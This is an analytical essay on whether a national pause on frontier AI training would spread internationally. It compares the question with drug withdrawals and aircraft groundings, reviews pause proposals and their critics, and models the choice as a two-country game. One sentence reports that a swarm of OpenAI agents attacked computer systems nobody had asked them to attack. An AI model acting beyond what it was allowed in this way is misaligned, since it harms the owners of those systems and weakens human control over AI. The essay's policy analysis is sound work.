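With eight possible conditions and six main cases, several explanations will fit equally well. People also remember the MAX and AstraZeneca suspensions partly because they spread. A suspension that only one country orders seldom becomes famous, so spreading looks more common than it is.

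Drug withdrawals give some idea of how large this bias could be. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every prescription drug that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of suspected harm. Nearly all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

| Where the drug was withdrawn | Drugs | Share |
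|---|---|---|
| One country only | 179 | 39% |
| Two or more countries, but not worldwide | 240 | 52% |
| Worldwide | 43 | 9% |

For these drugs, withdrawals confined to one country were about four times as common as worldwide withdrawals. Some of the drugs were never sold in many countries, so the figures exaggerate how often other regulators considered a withdrawal and declined to follow. But regulators did sometimes disagree about the same drug. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States at first only required closer liver monitoring.

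Drug withdrawals also move more slowly than groundings. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and in 71% of cases the best evidence was case reports, which regulators can easily interpret differently. Ministers deciding about an old painkiller also rarely have to explain the same day why neighbouring countries have stopped using it.

Even this list leaves out every drug that prompted safety concerns but stayed on sale everywhere. Similar gaps exist in aviation, where a decision to keep flying attracts little attention unless something goes wrong later. No regulator grounded the MAX in the 19 weeks after the Lion Air crash, and few people would know this today if a second MAX had not crashed.

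## Whether a pause on frontier AI would spread between countries

By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, wanted some way to slow AI development, though few of them wanted to stop it. A slowdown, unlike the bans on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, would affect both training (the computation that produces a new model) and the growing share of AI research that AI systems do themselves.

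### What people have proposed

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask for a slower pace now.

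In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, that summer, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among democracies, and then with China. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without halting training.

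Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a US law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit evaluators, and would limit how fast they use AI to build better AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

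The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After learning of the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a halt on training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, unless its safety can be guaranteed. It says individual countries should start now, the United States above all. But it doesn't expect any country to maintain a pause for long while its competitors continue, so it also wants every UN member to sign a treaty and an international agency to approve large training runs. Companies built models more powerful than GPT-4 long ago, so this pause would be far more disruptive now than when the group proposed it.

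The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and some research would also be forbidden. The halt might last decades. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for its R1 model, so the ban would cover many projects besides the largest American ones. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

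In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that anything binding is possible until a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They point out that international nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl and new banking rules followed the 2008 crash, and they urge governments to draft treaties in advance. Fukushima supports only part of this argument, since it led to joint stress tests but not to joint shutdowns. The OpenAI incident also shows that a warning can be too mild, because it hurt nobody and no run of national suspensions followed.

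### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than small ones can, and a speed limit would hold back everyone trying to overtake the leader. Karpf, who favours regulation, is suspicious for a similar reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and he does not want the industry to police itself.

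The charge of self-interest deserves weight, though a self-interested proposal can also be a good one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the November announcement, so investors evidently did not see it as a great sacrifice, although one morning's trading proves little. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

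The other main objection is that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump's version was "whoever wins AI, wins". Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a quarter of that, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is between a third and a half. If the law imposed that wait on every new model and Chinese companies did not slow down, the waits for two or three models would use up the lead. That is the worst case, since American companies could keep working with their older models while they waited.

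Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead would cover, how long it would last and what it would be worth. Factories, energy and alliances also make a country powerful. He adds that if AI became strong enough to outweigh these, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

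So far the US government has sided with the opponents of a slowdown. On 29 September six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

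### What the Chinese government has said

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, mainly because he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry attacked the essay too (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

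China's leaders have acknowledged AI's risks. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them. At a summit in Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). China and the United States agreed there to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

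None of these Chinese statements includes an offer to slow development in return for an American slowdown. They are compatible with such an offer, though probably not with one that comes with tighter chip controls.

### Why one country's pause might spread

A pause on frontier AI would need very few participants because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, whereas dozens of regulators had to decide about the 737 MAX. If those two countries agreed, Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions.

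The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply to a country that refused to pause. The restriction would work slowly, because the country's existing chips would keep running.

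Companies that are behind also learn from the leader. They read its papers, copy its products and train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. If the leader stopped, they would have less to copy. If, for example, Chinese companies progressed half as fast without new American models to learn from, the six-month lead would last a year. After that, they would have to make new advances themselves, at their own expense, and their government would have a better reason to consider a pause than it had while they were catching up.

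Regulators can also restrict access to large markets. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company facing such restrictions would have to weigh continued development against the risk of losing its European customers.

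Fear of blame did the most to spread the MAX and vaccine suspensions, and it could work for or against an AI pause. After a serious AI accident, a leader whose country was still training larger models would risk blame, as ministers did in March 2021 if they kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine while other countries suspended it. Without an accident, voters are more likely to blame a leader for letting the country fall behind.

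### Why it might stay partial

A country that keeps training while others pause gains a lead and may also attract their researchers and investment. This is the form of leakage that matters most for an AI pause. The holdouts in earlier cases had much less to gain. Poland, for example, gained nothing at Germany's expense by continuing to vaccinate. The pausing countries would also remain exposed to an accident in the country that continued, just as Germany remained exposed to accidents at French reactors.

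Training is also hard to observe. Anyone can see whether an aircraft is flying, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues think governments could still verify a halt, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that can be counted and tracked. Their treaty would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored site. Those 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take a week to reach the 10²² operations at which training needs approval, but about two years to reach the 10²⁴ at which it is banned. So the rule would work better against large secret projects than small ones.

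The inspections are the harder part. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, because reliable built-in monitoring devices do not yet exist. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty. A deal limited to counting chips is easier to imagine, because counting chips reveals less than inspecting weights. The original version of the Chip Security Act, one of the bills that Amodei supports, would have required exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. Its sponsors wanted to stop smuggling to China, but a treaty would need the same technology.

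Companies have already published the weights of some models, such as DeepSeek's R1. Nobody can recall R1 from every computer that holds a copy, and others can develop it further with far less computing power than it took to build. Training is also getting cheaper. PauseAI expects that potentially superintelligent models might eventually cost a few thousand dollars to train, and would limit the publication of better methods to delay this. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a working agreement between the United States and China would fail in perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it against the next most capable country.

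Finally, AI has no certifying regulator whose judgment other countries already rely on. US officials came closest to that role in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But no other country has agreed to follow US decisions about models, and China is very unlikely to be the first to do so.

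### A two-country table

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. But executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did are describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does and continues only because it fears pausing alone. Reassurance that the other side will pause can solve an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma.

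Suppose that two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. A catastrophe costs both of them 100, whoever causes it. If one country continues alone, it gains a lead worth *L* and the other loses the same amount. The chance of a catastrophe is *p* if one country continues and *q* if both do. If both pause, each scores 0. The other scores are then:

- continuing alone: *L* − 100*p*
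- pausing alone: −*L* − 100*p*
- both continuing: −100*q*

In the first version, the lead is worth 10 and the countries think the risk is high, with *p* at 15% and *q* at 20%. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

| High perceived risk | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| A continues | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

If B pauses, A prefers to pause too, because 0 is better than −5. If B continues, A prefers to continue, because −20 is better than −25. This is the assurance game. In the second version, the lead is worth the same, but the countries think *p* is only 4% and *q* is 6%.

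| Low perceived risk | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 6 |
| A continues | 6, −14 | −6, −6 |

Now A continues in either case, and so does B, although both would rather have 0 than −6. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

A country moves from one version to the other when *L* passes 100*p*. A government that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if one country continues should therefore match a pause, unless it values the lead more than a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. That seems an easy choice if the catastrophe is human extinction, though someone who believes that the loser of the race will live under the winner's rule may value the lead nearly as much as avoiding extinction. In the first version, doubling the value of the lead to 20 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma even if the risk stays the same. Trump's remark about winning implies a high *L*,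 and his dismissal of the dangers implies a low *p*. Bauschard's questions about what a lead is worth are reasons to lower *L*.

A country would pause alone only if *L* were less than 100(*q* − *p*), the amount by which its restraint reduces the danger. That amount is 5 in the first version, and close to zero for anyone who agrees with Scher and colleagues that a single developer continuing is enough to cause the disaster.

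Even in the assurance game, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could lower that threshold. If they exposed cheating by B early enough to halve the lead B could gain, A would score −20 by pausing alone, the same as if both continued, so it would lose nothing by trying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 6 by holding out alone, so outside pressure could make it prefer to join if sanctions or lost markets reduced its payoff by more than 6.

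A pause would spread only if both countries see the game this way. If A believes the second table and B the first, A continues whatever B does, and B, knowing this, continues too. The tables also omit the benefits of AI. A government that expects these benefits to outweigh the shared danger would rather have both countries continue than both pause, so it faces no dilemma. Amodei and PauseAI both take the dangers seriously, and much of their disagreement is about how the benefits compare with those dangers.

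### If the United States, China or the EU paused first

An American pause would most resemble the grounding of the Boeing 787, when other countries quickly followed the FAA. The United States has similar influence in AI because it has the leading developers and much of the control over chips. But DeepSeek builds its own models and needs no American approval, whereas foreign airlines were flying an American aircraft. The 787 was also grounded everywhere, so no airline lost business to a foreign rival that was still flying it.

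Washington would probably tighten its chip controls during a pause, to make the six months last longer. That would reduce what China could gain by continuing, but it would also make the pause look like an attempt to freeze the American lead, which is roughly how Beijing read Amodei's essay. Offering to relax some controls in exchange for inspections might work better, though it would give up part of the advantage that makes a pause tolerable to many Americans.

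If China paused first, its pause would resemble its freeze on new reactors after Fukushima more than its grounding of the 737 MAX, which other countries followed within hours. Existing reactors kept running during the freeze, as current AI models could during a halt to new training. No other country followed the reactor freeze, but other countries had little reason to care about it, whereas American companies would care a great deal if their main foreign competitors stopped.

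A Chinese pause would remove the strongest argument against an American one, since the United States could slow down without being overtaken. It would also tempt the United States to turn a six-month lead into a permanent one. Much would depend on whether American officials believed that China had really stopped. The inspections that could prove this are the ones China has been least willing to accept, and without them many people in Washington would assume that training had moved to a secret site.

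The EU has few frontier developers, so an EU pause would mainly keep out foreign models. This most resembles EASA's ban on the Boeing 737 MAX, which began while the US regulator still approved the plane. That ban also stopped airlines based elsewhere from flying the MAX to Europe, whereas an AI company that lost its European customers could keep offering the same model to everyone else.

The EU's AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could keep a new model off the EU market but has no clear power to stop a company from training it in Texas. In 2023 OpenAI met most of Italy's demands within four weeks because doing so cost little. Giving up the next generation of models would cost far more than a fine of 3% of turnover, so a company might reasonably prefer to leave the EU market.

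The Dutch government's control over exports of ASML's machines gives Europe more leverage, at least for a few years. But Wilkinson and colleagues describe the EU as moving away from safety and towards competitiveness, so a pause that starts in Europe is the least likely of the three. Companies are more likely to adopt European testing requirements worldwide, because one set of tests is simpler than several. Standards would then spread further than any pause, as they did with the stress tests after Fukushima.

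### Who restarts first

Even if all countries began a pause on the same day, they could end it on different days. Scher and colleagues would continue the pause, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, while Amodei speaks of gaining a year or two. Two governments could sign the same agreement while expecting pauses of such different lengths.

The order in which countries restarted would matter more for AI than it did for aircraft. American and Chinese regulators cleared the MAX more than a year apart, and airlines survived the delay. Suppose both countries paused AI development when the United States was six months ahead. If China resumed three months before the United States, the American lead would shrink to three months. If China resumed earlier by as long as the MAX gap, it would be more than six months ahead. Each government would know this from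 the start, so each would want to be ready to resume as soon as the other did. Both would therefore have reason to keep buying chips and collecting data during the pause. The faster they could restart, the more easily a rumour that the other had resumed might end the pause.

A fixed end date would let everyone resume together, but the date might arrive before anyone had made the technology safer. A safety condition avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when developers have met it. The EMA's verdict settled that question for most of the European vaccine suspensions. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could supply some of the evidence for a similar verdict on AI. They would need to work inside both Chinese and American companies, and both governments would have to accept their findings even if they found that developers had not met the condition.
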